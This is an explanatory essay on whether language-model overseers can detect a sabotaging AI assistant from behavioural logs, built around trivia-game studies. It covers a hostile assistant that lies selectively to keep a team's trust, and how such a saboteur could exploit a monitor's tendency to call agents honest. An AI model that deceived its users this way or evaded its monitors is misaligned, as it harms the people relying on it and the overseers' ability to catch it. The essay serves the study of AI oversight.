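# Whether language-model overseers can detect adversarial intent from behaviour alone

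## What it means to judge intent from behaviour alone

An overseer is a language model that reads a record of other agents' behaviour and judges whether one of them has adversarial intent, the aim of harming the team or its goal. The agents may be people, programs or other language models. The record, called the behavioural trace, contains the agents' observable actions and messages and others' responses to them. It excludes private reasoning and models' internal activations.

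Suppose three people answer trivia questions as a team with the help of an AI assistant, which picks the wrong option on three of ten questions. The overseer does not have the questions and cannot check the answers. It has a record of which option each member chose, what the people wrote to one another and how much weight they gave to the assistant. It must judge from this record whether the assistant is sabotaging them.

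The example closely follows a real experiment. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 25 teams of three students play 25 rounds of trivia with an assistant whose accuracy was fixed at 75% for the first ten rounds. From round 11 the assistant was hostile, and a planning algorithm decided when it should lie. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) later gave records of those games to language models and asked them to judge the assistant's intent. Three wrong answers in ten are about what an honest assistant with 75% accuracy would give, but a saboteur trying to keep the team's trust could also give three.

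The question matters because one overseer may have to monitor agents on many tasks, and it may know less about each task than the agents do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that supervision gets harder as the supervised system's capabilities increasingly exceed its supervisor's, especially at machine speed and scale. Their ideal is "informed oversight", in which the overseer knows everything the AI system knew when it produced an output. An overseer that has only a trace is near the opposite extreme. If the trace is enough, a single model could monitor work it does not understand; otherwise, someone has to supply knowledge of the task for each new deployment.

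### Hostile intent, honest error and compromise

Employers have long had to distinguish the same cases among their staff. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, distinguishes negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them, from accidental ones, who might mistype an email address, and intentional ones, who act for gain or out of a grievance. It defines sabotage as deliberate action to harm an organisation's infrastructure, and its examples include not following maintenance or IT procedures. Its examples of negligence include ignoring messages to install updates. A log of missed updates could therefore be evidence of negligence or sabotage, depending on why the person missed them.

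Shah and colleagues classify harms from AI systems by who intends the harm and what the system knew. In misuse, a user directs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance. Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so they include the errors of an assistant that is bad at history questions and of one that missed something the humans said aloud.

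They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include learned biases such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Misalignment is therefore a wider category than adversarial intent. The difference matters in the trivia game from *Learning to Lie*. When the hostile assistant lied, it sided with the player who had been most accurate so far, if that player was wrong in the current round. A sycophantic assistant that always follows the strongest player would give the same wrong answer in that round without aiming to harm anyone.

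An attacker can take over a well-meaning agent by prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the agent reads, or by poisoning its training data. The intent to harm is then the attacker's, and the agent may be following what it takes for legitimate orders. Rex Booth, the security chief of the software vendor SailPoint, counts AI agents among an organisation's insiders. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, he calls it "incredibly difficult" to tell malice, human mistake and a compromised account apart when the credentials are legitimate. This is a practitioner's opinion, not a measurement. The owner of a compromised agent has to find and close the attacker's way in, while an unskilled agent may only need easier work. An overseer that can answer only "hostile" or "honest" does not help the owner choose between these responses.

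The accuracy of a statement also doesn't establish the intent behind it. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) defines deception as a mismatch between what writers claim and what they believe. On that definition, someone who writes that the Earth goes round the Sun while believing the opposite is deceiving the reader with a true sentence, and a sincere error is not deception. A saboteur can likewise give correct answers to earn trust for later.

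It is hard to establish such an aim even with full access to the agent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, with no thought of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. An observer can tell the dog's case from the poker player's by changing what the target of the deception believes and checking whether the behaviour changes too. An overseer that reads a finished trace cannot run that test. Smith and colleagues add that the facts may not settle claims about the beliefs and goals of present language models at all. The trivia experiment avoids this problem because its designers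 wrote the goal of damaging the team into the assistant's reward function, which makes its "hostile" label more secure than one on a misbehaving commercial agent would be.

### Grades of task knowledge

Task-specific knowledge is anything the overseer knows about the particular task, and it comes in separable pieces:

- The content of the task, such as the question and the wording of the options. An overseer that has the content can often work out the answer itself, and can judge whether a mistake is one that a sincere agent might make.
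- The answer key, the record of which option was correct. It is possible to have the key while the question and the options stay hidden. The overseer can then count errors, but cannot tell a trick question from a simple one.
- The rules and roles: how the team scores, who may speak, what the assistant is there to do.
- The usual rate of honest error, including how it varies with difficulty. The prompt that Musaffar, Singh and Bullo wrote for their overseers supplies some of this, with a note that the assistant will be right less often on harder questions.
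- The saboteur's likely strategy. In some runs of the same study the prompt also explained that a malicious assistant may side with the mistaken players when the team is split, and will answer correctly when the whole team is correct.

An overseer can have some of these five grades of task knowledge without the others. It can hold the answer key without seeing the content, or know from past records how often assistants err without having either. "Without task knowledge" can therefore mean the absence of any one of the five, so two studies that both use the phrase may have tested different things. Strictly task-agnostic detection uses none of them and should therefore work on other tasks. An overseer that never sees a trivia question but receives the correct answer after every round does not meet this standard, because on many real tasks nobody can give it the correct answer.

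### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

The arithmetic of any such verdict is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the agent is hostile before the overseer sees any evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the agent is hostile, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the agent is honest. The evidence favours hostility if the ratio is above 1 and honesty if it is below 1.

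Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 assistants are saboteurs, so the prior odds of sabotage are 1 to 49, and that a saboteur answers each question wrongly half the time, independently of its other answers. It has about a 12% chance of getting exactly three of ten questions wrong. An honest assistant with 75% accuracy has a 25% chance of the same score, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.47, and the three errors lower the probability of sabotage from 2% to just under 1%. If an honest assistant is instead right 95% of the time, it has only about a 1% chance of that score. The likelihood ratio is then about 11, and the same three errors raise the probability of sabotage from 2% to about 19%. The two results differ only because the overseer assumes a different accuracy for honest assistants.

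An overseer with the answer key can count the three errors. If it also knows the saboteur's strategy and the rate of honest error, it can work out how probable those errors are from a hostile assistant and from an honest one. Knowing the task's content and rules refines both probabilities, because honest agents are less likely to get an easy question wrong than a hard one. An overseer without the key has to use other evidence, such as how often the assistant contradicts the majority, but then it needs to know how often an honest assistant would do that.

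Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this need does not go away with more observation. They split an agent into a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which is whatever turns the want into action, with all its skill and all its biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A competent saboteur and a helper who is wrong in exactly the right places can leave the same trace. In their notation the probability of a behaviour given a goal is

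P(behaviour | goal) = Σ P(behaviour | goal, planner) × P(planner)

with the sum running over all possible planners. The quantity is undefined until somebody says how probable the different planners are, that is, how competent the agent is likely to be and in what ways it errs. A preference for simple explanations does not rescue the inference either. They argue that, next to any reasonable account of an agent, there is another of about the same complexity with the opposite goal.

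The theorem is about inference with no assumptions. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann take that as a sign that people share assumptions about how others think. An overseer may have picked up similar assumptions from its training data. The theorem does not show whether those assumptions fit an AI assistant in a trivia game, or an agent doing work that few people have described.

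Courts have faced questions about both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio in trials of nurses suspected of killing patients. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) point out that these cases leave uncertain whether there was a crime at all, as well as who committed it. There are perhaps a dozen proven cases a year among many millions of health workers, so the prior odds are tiny. Jane Bolding, an American nurse, was on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, when no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist told the court that the odds of this happening by chance were about one in 100 trillion, but the judge acquitted her. That figure addresses only chance, and there are other innocent explanations, such as a nurse looking after the sickest patients. The probability of the evidence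 if the nurse is innocent has to take all such explanations into account, and finding them requires knowledge of the ward.

Behaviour that fits innocent and malicious intent equally well should change the odds of malice very little. Gill (2026), in *There to care; not to kill*, writes that where people are dying and mistakes are common, malicious, accidental and unavoidable harm are very difficult to tell apart. He describes how observers of Lucy Letby, a British nurse imprisoned for murdering babies in her care, took her careful work for a ruse. Gill campaigns for a retrial in the case, so he is not neutral. The statistical point holds whether or not she is guilty. Careful work is common among honest nurses, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 unless there is reason to expect it more often from killers.

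### Measuring an overseer

To measure how well an overseer does, researchers run it on cases whose true status they know and count the outcomes. Let it judge 1,000 assistants, of which 20 are hostile:

| | Overseer flags | Overseer does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are hostile, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of hostile cases that the overseer flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are hostile, 16 of 65, or about 25%. So about three in four flagged cases are honest, even though the overseer catches most hostile cases and clears 95% of honest ones.

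The odds formula gives the same answer. A flag is 16 times as likely for a hostile assistant as for an honest one (80% divided by 5%), so multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 49 by 16 gives posterior odds of 16 to 49. If 500 of the 1,000 assistants were hostile, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 94%. A precision figure from a test set that is half hostile therefore does not apply where sabotage is rare.

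Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can mislead even more. The overseer in the table is right 94.7% of the time, but a program that calls every assistant honest would score 98% without catching anyone. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo give this reason for reporting recall and false positive rate when their overseers judge single rounds. They use accuracy only for longer stretches of play, where half the samples are hostile and guessing scores 50%.

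## The trivia-game experiment with language-model overseers

The language models in the overseer study judged completed games. Musaffar and colleagues had run these games for *Learning to Lie* to measure how much a hostile assistant can harm a team, not to test detection. That purpose determined some features of the data that matter a great deal for an overseer, such as when the assistant turned hostile.

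### The game and the harm

The 75 players took part in person. In each round, the team chose an easy, medium or hard question, and each player answered it alone and rated their confidence. The players then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question in a chat and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. Finally, they learned the correct answer and their score.

The influence points determined the score:

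Score = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of points that player i gives to team member j, and pⱼ is 1 if that member answered correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose that only player 1 and the assistant are right, and that the three players give those two a combined 60%, 70% and 40% of their points. The team scores 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.7 out of a possible 3. Players do best by giving their points to whoever is most likely to be right, so the points show, round by round, how much they trust each member. They share out the points before they learn the answer, so a lie that nobody suspects at the time can't lower the assistant's share until the next round.

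The questions were difficult. In a breakdown of 15 teams' worth of rounds, Musaffar and colleagues report that teams chose hard questions about half the time. Average accuracy was 63% on easy questions, 42% on medium ones and 35% on hard ones, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. An assistant that was right 75% of the time was therefore probably better than most of the players, so they had good reason to rely on it during the ten honest rounds.

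From round 11 the assistant lied selectively and kept some of the team's trust by helping in other rounds. It attacked in 260 of the 375 hostile rounds, or 69%, so its accuracy fell from 75% to at most about 31%. The lies became more frequent towards the end of the game, when the assistant had less to lose from the team's distrust.

Twelve teams faced one version of the hostile assistant and thirteen faced another. Musaffar and colleagues compared scores in the first ten rounds with scores in the last 15, and the average fell under both versions. The drop was statistically significant for the thirteen teams (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a drop this large less than 1% of the time) but not for the twelve (p = 0.12). Tiredness or boredom could explain part of the drop, because no team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant for comparison. The mix of question difficulties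 barely changed, so a shift towards harder questions could not explain it.

The players noticed that something was wrong. They gave fewer points to the assistant's chosen option as its failures accumulated, and under the more damaging version this trend was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But the researchers judged that the distrust came too late, after the assistant had already done significant harm. To be of much use to the players, an overseer would have to warn them before they became suspicious themselves.

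*Learning to Lie* also includes a first trial of language models as players in these games. Musaffar and colleagues replayed the recorded rounds and had each model divide 100 points among the team members. They gave the models the chat, everyone's answers, a list of who had been right in earlier rounds, and a warning that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. Over the whole game, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly below the human teams and DeepSeek-R1 slightly above them. All four did significantly worse once the attacks began. Scores fell most for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, mainly because they had scored highest while the assistant was honest. Access to the chat raised GPT-4o-mini's score noticeably, while a longer history of results made little difference.

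These models lost points to the saboteur despite a warning and a record of its errors. But a model that is poor at dividing points in each round could still be good at giving one verdict on the assistant.

### From game log to verdict

For the overseer study, Musaffar and colleagues converted each round into a structured record with labelled fields for the question's difficulty, the option that each player and the assistant chose (a number from 1 to 4), the influence points, the chat messages and the correct option. However, the paper elsewhere describes the correct answers as withheld. The record omits the question itself and the list of options.

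The assistant sent no chat messages, so it contributed only its choices to the record, one number per round. Almost everything else in the record comes from the people around it. If a player complains in the chat that the AI is wrong again, an overseer can reach the right verdict by repeating the player's opinion. Musaffar and colleagues partly anticipated this by warning in their prompt that people may be biased against the AI and quick to distrust it even when it is helping.

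A sample round printed in *Learning to Lie* shows how little a single record may reveal about intent. Two players had picked Berkshire and the third Hertfordshire, and the assistant also picked Hertfordshire. The players joked, called it a coin toss and drifted towards Hertfordshire, and one admitted that the AI's answer was the only reason. The assistant was still honest in this round, the fourth. But a saboteur trying to pull a divided team towards a wrong answer would also side with one camp and hope that the others followed. The correct answer and the assistant's conduct in other rounds distinguish the two cases.

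The length of the window determines how many of those other rounds the overseer sees. Musaffar and colleagues built three sets of samples from the 25 games:

- The 10-round set has 50 samples, two per team. The honest one is rounds 1 to 10, and the hostile one is a randomly placed stretch of ten consecutive rounds from the last 15.
- The 5-round set has 100 samples, four per team. Two are the halves of the honest phase, and two come from the three five-round blocks of the hostile phase.
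- The 1-round set contains all 625 rounds as separate samples. Here the overseer has to pick out attack rounds, so a round in which the hostile assistant told the truth counts as normal.

A model then labelled each sample. Prompted to act as a moderator, it chose between two verdicts: "malicious", for an AI that intentionally gives wrong answers to sabotage the team, and "normal" or "helpful", for one that tries to assist even if it sometimes errs. In some runs, the model had to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In some, the prompt also described how a saboteur would behave, but the published results do not show which runs included that description.

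All the models came from OpenAI: GPT-4o, released in 2024, and GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o3, released in 2025. Only o3 was trained as a reasoning model. Musaffar and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, training it further on labelled examples from the game. They made one version for 5-round samples and one for single rounds, training each on 50 examples, half of them hostile.

The original design of the game limits what any of these tests can show about intent. Every honest sample comes from the first ten rounds and every hostile one from the last 15, so "hostile" always coincides with "late". An untuned model has no basis for connecting the two, but a fine-tuned one could learn to, for example if players chatted less later in the game. The assistant's error rate also rose sharply when it turned hostile. The data contain no honest assistant that was wrong 69% of the time, so an overseer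 that flagged every error-prone assistant, whatever its motives, would have scored no worse.

### Results by window

| Window | Model | Written reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | o3 | yes | 82.0% accuracy |
| 10 rounds | GPT-4.1 | yes | 81.2% accuracy |
| 10 rounds | GPT-4.1-mini | yes | 69.4% accuracy |
| 10 rounds | GPT-4o | yes | 51.2% accuracy |
| 5 rounds | o3 | yes | 82.4% accuracy |
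| 5 rounds | GPT-4.1 | yes | 79.4% accuracy |
| 5 rounds | GPT-4.1-mini | no | 50.0% accuracy |
| 5 rounds | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | no | 82.6% accuracy |
| 1 round | all untuned models | not stated | recall 0%, false positive rate 0% |
| 1 round | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | not stated | recall 100%, false positive rate 17.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy in the 10- and 5-round tests. With ten rounds, o3 and GPT-4.1 were right about 80% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini also did better than chance, but GPT-4o's accuracy was not significantly above it (p = 0.311).

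Musaffar and colleagues report margins of error that are too narrow for judging how the models would do on new teams, which is probably what readers want to know. They give GPT-4.1 a score of 81.2%, with a 95% interval of 79.8% to 82.6%. There were only 50 samples, and 81.2% of 50 is 40.6, so the score has to be an average over repeated runs. The interval apparently describes how much the model's answers varied between runs on the same 50 samples. For new teams, the ordinary formula for 50 independent samples gives a margin of about 11 points either way, or roughly 70% to 92%. That is still well above chance, and so is the corresponding range for GPT-4.1-mini, 57% to 82%. But the gap between o3 and GPT-4.1 is less than half a sample, which is too small to show which is the better overseer. Speed may matter more in practice, since o3 took over 3.5 times as long per prompt.

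Accuracy alone also does not show what kind of mistakes the overseers made. An accuracy of 82% on 25 honest and 25 hostile samples means nine errors. These could all be missed saboteurs, which would mean 64% recall and no false alarms, or all false alarms, which would mean 100% recall and a 36% false positive rate. Someone deciding whether to deploy the overseer where sabotage is rare would need to know how the errors were split, and the published figures for the longer windows do not give that.

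Halving the window from 10 rounds to 5 barely changed the scores of o3 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-mini's score seems to have fallen from 69.4% to 50.0% because it called every sample honest. However, it wrote out its reasoning only in the 10-round test, so the shorter window may not have caused the drop.

Fine-tuning raised the same model to 82.6%, level with o3. This was a fairly easy test, because the model had usually trained on other parts of the games it was judging. Musaffar and colleagues picked 50 of the 100 samples at random for training and tested on the rest, and each team had supplied four samples. The model may therefore have learned something about those particular players. For single rounds, they used a stricter test, taking all the training examples from three teams and excluding those teams from the test.

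With only one round to read, no untuned model flagged anything. This is an extreme case of benign bias, the tendency to answer "honest" whatever the evidence. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini caught every attack round in the 22 test teams and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the other rounds. Those teams played 550 rounds, 215 to 235 of them attacks, which means 56 to 60 false alarms and about four correct flags in every five. That precision depends on attacks making up roughly 40% of rounds, a far higher share than any employer would expect. An overseer with the answer key would get a similar result by flagging every wrong answer. It would catch all the attacks and wrongly flag the honest assistant's own errors, about 55 in these teams' 220 honest rounds.

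Musaffar and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the training examples, half of which were attacks. They reduce the false alarms by classifying an assistant as adversarial only after several flagged rounds. The best accuracy with this method is about 78%.

Since the assistant lied more as the game went on, it should have been hardest to catch soon after round 10, when a warning would have helped the team most. The study does not report separate results for the early and late parts of the hostile phase. It also does not compare the overseers' detection with the players' own growing distrust, so it is unknown whether any overseer would have caught the assistant before the team did.

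### Withholding difficulty and influence points

To find out which parts of the record the overseers relied on, Musaffar and colleagues repeated the 10-round test with question difficulty and influence points removed from the record. Only o3's verdicts got worse. The other three models improved despite having less information, and GPT-4o, which had been at chance, now did significantly better than guessing.

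Their explanation is that explicit reasoning may "overfit to secondary features", meaning that o3 relied heavily on minor details while simpler models used a wider range of behavioural cues. This is hard to reconcile with the method, because all four models had written out their reasoning in the original 10-round test. The influence points are also a behavioural cue, perhaps the most direct one, since they record how far the people trusted the assistant.

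The prompt suggests another explanation, which nobody has tested. It contained an innocent reading of each of the two withheld items: low trust in the assistant could be human prejudice, and wrong answers were to be expected on hard questions, which made up about half the total. A model that accepted these notes could excuse most of a saboteur's behaviour, but it had less basis for doing so without the difficulty ratings and the points. The note about difficulty may even have been misleading, because *Learning to Lie* describes the honest assistant's accuracy as fixed at 75% and does not mention any variation by question.

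The test removed the chat and the correct option together, and no run removed only one of them, so their effects cannot be separated. The chat is more relevant to whether the models detected the sabotage themselves, because it may contain the players' accusations and had helped GPT-4o-mini when that model played the game.

### Conclusions, limits and follow-up

Musaffar and colleagues conclude that language models can recognise strategic deception from behavioural traces alone, given enough rounds, and that modest fine-tuning largely makes up for seeing only a few rounds. They see such overseers as monitoring tools that would flag risky behaviour for a person to investigate or trigger a more detailed audit.

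Without any training on the game, o3 and GPT-4.1 both told the hostile phase from the honest one far more often than chance. This supports only part of the abstract's claim that models can do so "in real-time, and without task-specific information". Round-by-round detection worked only after fine-tuning on 50 labelled rounds of the same game with the same kind of saboteur, which are task-specific information. The abstract also claims that simple heuristics do not easily identify the malicious behaviour, but the paper reports no test of any heuristic, so it is unclear how much the language models added beyond, say, a running count of errors.

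The researchers acknowledge several limits. Their saboteur planned its lies against the human players and did not know about an overseer. A saboteur that optimised against the detector might learn to look cooperative and exploit the models' tendency to call agents honest, so they recommend using behavioural oversight alongside other safeguards. They do not know whether the finding carries over to other settings, and suggest testing it next in social deduction games, in which some players secretly work against the rest. Because the overseers read old logs, nobody knows how a live team would respond to a warning, and a false alarm in round 5 could deprive the players of a good adviser.

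The work is at an early stage. The study appeared in April 2026 at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. ICLR accepted *Learning to Lie* for its main programme. The workshop's call for papers (ICLR's *From Human Cognition to AI Reasoning*, 2026) invited work in progress as well as finished research. The lead researcher's list of papers, *Publications of A. K. Musaffar*, shows no follow-up, and no replication with newer models appears to have been published. All the figures come from four models from 2024 and 2025 and one set of 25 games. A more capable model might well do better on the same logs, but a higher score would not show that it had recognised intent, because the logs include no honest assistant that was as inaccurate as the saboteur.

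## How much that overseer knew about the task

Musaffar and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of whether their overseers could see the right answers. They first say that the record of each round included the chat, everyone's choices, the influence points "and the ground-truth answer". Two paragraphs later, they say they deliberately withheld the questions, answer options and ground-truth answers from the model so that it had to rely on "patterns of behavior rather than semantic correctness".

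Which account is true matters a great deal, because an overseer with the answer key can count the assistant's mistakes, and this assistant made nearly three times as many once it turned hostile.

### What the prompt contained

The models probably had the answer key. In an appendix, Musaffar and colleagues print the prompt they used, and its list of fields includes "Correct Option". A prompt is better evidence of what a model received than a general description of the method. Their conclusion also fits this reading, since it gives the questions and the options as examples of withheld information but doesn't mention the answers. The main text is inaccurate about the data on at least one other point. It describes the single-round set as "highly skewed toward benign behavior", although 260 of its 625 rounds, or 42%, are attacks.

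Some doubt remains about the longer windows, because the printed prompt is written for single rounds. The only change Musaffar and colleagues mention for 5 and 10 rounds is that the innocent verdict is called "helpful" instead of "normal". They built the longer samples by joining single-round records, which would have included the key, but they do not print a complete longer sample.

Peer reviewers could easily have missed the contradiction. The ICLR workshop's organisers did not require them to read appendices, so a reviewer could have accepted the paper without seeing the prompt.

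The overseers also had some of every other kind of task knowledge:

| Task knowledge | What the overseer received |
|---|---|
| Content | No questions or lists of options, but a chat in which players may name them |
| Answer key | A "Correct Option" field, according to the printed prompt |
| Rules and roles | The setting (a trivia game) and the assistant's role, which is to suggest answers without chatting |
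| Rate of honest error | Each question's difficulty, and a note that accuracy is lower on harder questions |
| Saboteur's strategy | A definition of malice as intentionally giving wrong answers; in some runs, an account of when the saboteur lies |

The overseer relied heavily on the definition of malice in its prompt. Nobody could use that definition to monitor an agent that writes reports or negotiates contracts, because such work has no numbered option that is simply wrong. Someone would first have to decide what counts as sabotage for those tasks and write a new prompt.

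An overseer could learn even more from the optional account of the saboteur's strategy. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar and colleagues simplified the saboteur's planning with two fixed rules: it answers correctly when all three players are right, and wrongly when all three are wrong. The addition to the overseer's prompt includes both rules, so an overseer that received it had a fair summary of the saboteur's actual program. The summary is of little use without the answer key, because applying any part of it requires knowing whether the players were right.

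It is unclear how many of the reported results relied on this help. Musaffar and colleagues made models write out their reasoning by adding an instruction to include "these three points". The phrase could refer to the three notes in the standard prompt, about human prejudice, the assistant's silence in the chat and question difficulty, or to the strategy addition's three examples of how a saboteur lies. If it refers to the examples, every run with written reasoning probably included them, and those runs produced all the successful results from untuned models.

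### What a count of wrong answers would achieve

The study did not test the answer key by itself, but its published counts are enough for a rough calculation. Musaffar and colleagues did not report the estimates that follow.

Suppose a program flags every single round in which the assistant gives a wrong answer. An attack is a deliberate wrong answer, so the program catches all 260 attacks. It also flags the honest assistant's errors, which should come to about a quarter of the 250 honest rounds. The other 115 rounds of the hostile phase raise no alarms if the assistant answered correctly in all of them. The program's results would be:

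Recall = 260 / 260 = 100%

False positive rate = (0.25 × 250) / (250 + 115) = 62.5 / 365 ≈ 17%

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini's results, 100% and 17.8%, are almost the same. The small difference is well within the chance variation in the honest assistant's errors.

The overseer's training examples would have taught it to treat wrong answers as malicious. The assistant answered wrongly in all 25 attack rounds and, if the 25 normal rounds were typical, in about four of those. The rule would therefore have classified roughly 46 of the 50 examples correctly, and a model that learned nothing else would produce the published result. Musaffar and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the high share of attacks in the training set. But if the overseer is flagging the honest assistant's mistakes, a different mix of examples would help only if something else in the record distinguished a mistake from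 a lie.

The model seems unlikely to have caught every attack without the answer key. Players discuss the question and divide their points before they learn the answer, so nothing they do within a single round can reveal that the assistant was wrong. When the assistant lies, it sides with the player who has been most accurate so far, which looks like sensible agreement with a good player in a record without the key. The model could perhaps have worked out an occasional answer from the chat, but probably not in all of the test teams' 215 or more attack rounds.

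The calculation depends on what counts as an attack, which Musaffar and colleagues do not define. Their count of 260 may leave out rounds in which all three players were wrong and the hostile assistant's fixed rule made it wrong too. Assuming the players erred independently, their published accuracy in the last 15 rounds implies that this happened in about 20% of hostile rounds. If so, the program would flag about 74 more rounds that the study counts as normal, and its false positive rate would be about 37%, far above the model's. A slightly longer rule, which flags a wrong answer only if at least one player was right, keeps recall at 100% and lowers the false positive rate to about 14%. Under either definition, a one-line rule that uses the answer key performs about as well as the fine-tuned model.

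The same approach works for longer windows, with a minimum number of errors for a "hostile" verdict:

| Window | Rule | Estimated result of the rule | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 5 or more wrong answers | 93% accuracy | 82.0% (o3) |
| 5 rounds | 3 or more wrong answers | 86% accuracy | 82.6% (GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned) |
| 1 round | any wrong answer | 100% recall, 17% false positive rate | 100% recall, 17.8% false positive rate (GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned) |

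Over the 10-round window, an assistant that errs 25% of the time has about an 8% chance of making five or more mistakes, while one that errs 69% of the time has about a 95% chance. With equal numbers of honest and hostile samples, a rule that labels an assistant hostile if it makes five or more mistakes is right about 93% of the time. It would make three or four errors in 50 samples, compared with o3's nine.

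These estimates assume that each round is independent and that the hostile assistant always lied at the same rate. Neither assumption is quite true, because the assistant planned its lies around its earlier results and lied more towards the end, and its two versions may have lied at different rates. If it lied 55% of the time in half of the hostile samples and 84% in the other half, the estimate for 10 rounds falls from 93% to just under 90%. Choosing five errors as the cut-off with hindsight also raised the estimate, but not by much. Under the original assumptions, cut-offs of four and six give about 88% and 91%.

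So a tally of errors would probably have beaten every model at 10 rounds. This casts doubt on the abstract's untested claim that simple heuristics do not suffice, which Musaffar and colleagues repeat on the conference's website. None of their four figures seems to test the claim. The figures cover the detection pipeline, the number of flagged rounds needed for a verdict, the models' speed and the test with some fields withheld. No later version of the paper seems to have appeared. *Learning to Lie* includes a simple baseline that gives every team member equal influence, but the baseline is used to predict the team's scores, not to detect a saboteur.

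The comparison is also evidence against the idea that o3 and GPT-4.1 were merely counting errors, because with the key and an accurate count they should have done better. They may have excused many of the errors, as the prompt encouraged them to, or given weight to less reliable evidence. The longer samples also may not have included the key, in which case 82% would be an impressive score. The published averages fit all of these explanations, and telling them apart would require the individual verdicts or a new run on the same logs. For single rounds, it would be simple to check whether the model was using the key, because its false alarms should then fall almost entirely on the honest assistant's wrong answers.

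### What the players' chat gives away

The record leaves out the question and the options, but the players talk about both. In the sample round from *Learning to Lie*, they type the names of two English counties while deciding between them. An overseer reading that chat learns what two of the four numbered options were and roughly what the question was about, but not enough to answer it. In another round, a player might repeat enough of the question for a language model to answer it from memory.

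Musaffar and colleagues recognised a version of this problem in the earlier study, so they did not give the trivia questions to the models that replayed the games, because the answers were likely to be in the models' training data. But the chat in their sample prompt still names the options. In the overseer study, they describe no attempt to remove such details from the messages, and nobody has counted how many rounds contain them.

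The chat can also reveal the answer key over several rounds. Players see the correct answer at the end of each round, so a complaint in round 13 may reveal that the assistant was wrong in round 12. The influence points reveal some of the same information, because players move points away from the assistant's choices after it fails. Deleting the "Correct Option" field would therefore make the key harder to recover, but some evidence of it would remain.

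All this is hard to reconcile with the introduction, where Musaffar and colleagues call the signal "strictly non-verbal" and say their overseers detect intent through action patterns alone. They may mean that the assistant never writes anything, which is true. But the overseer reads everything the three people write, including their opinions of the assistant.

### Order of play and shared teams

Even without the key, a fine-tuned model might distinguish honest samples from hostile ones because the hostile ones always come later in the game, and teams change as they play. In the 15 teams for which *Learning to Lie* gives a breakdown, average accuracy on easy questions rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 68% in the last 15.

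The round number would be the simplest clue. Musaffar and colleagues say that each record includes "the round state" but don't explain what that covers. The prompt's field list has no round number, so the models probably did not see one. If they did, a fine-tuned model could have scored 100% on the longer windows by labelling everything after round 10 hostile.

Reanalysing the existing games cannot fully separate the effects of the assistant's hostility from the effects of its appearing late in the game. Separating them would require new games in which some teams play all 25 rounds with an honest assistant or meet the hostile one first. An honest assistant that is wrong as often as the hostile one would be even more useful, because it would show whether an overseer can tell malice from incompetence.

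The fine-tuned model's 82.6% on 5-round samples may also overstate how well it would do with teams it had not seen, because the random split put samples from the same teams in both the training and test sets. On average, about 44 of the 50 test samples would come from a team that also appeared in the training set. A test sample might cover rounds 6 to 10 of a game whose first five rounds were in the training set, labelled as honest. Training ran through the 50 examples eight times, compared with twice for the single-round model, so the 5-round model had more opportunity to memorise how particular players wrote and shared out their points.

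The small number of samples also makes the untuned models' results uncertain. At 10 rounds, o3 gave 41 correct verdicts out of 50, or 82.0%. A standard 95% interval for that result runs from about 69% to 90%, while the reported interval is 80.4% to 83.6%. The reported intervals seem to reflect only variation between runs, since GPT-4.1-mini, which called every 5-round sample honest, has an interval of zero width.

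The error count would be subject to the same sampling noise, but if the overseer's true accuracy is 93%, it would have less than a 1% chance of making nine or more errors in 50 samples.

### Outcome feedback as part of the trace

There is a reasonable case for letting the overseer see the correct answers. The players learn them at the end of every round, as would anyone watching the game. On this view, the revealed answer is an observable event, and withholding it would leave the overseer knowing less than the people it is meant to protect. A rule that counts failures also needs no understanding of trivia, so it could work unchanged on any task where someone promptly finds out whether each answer was right.

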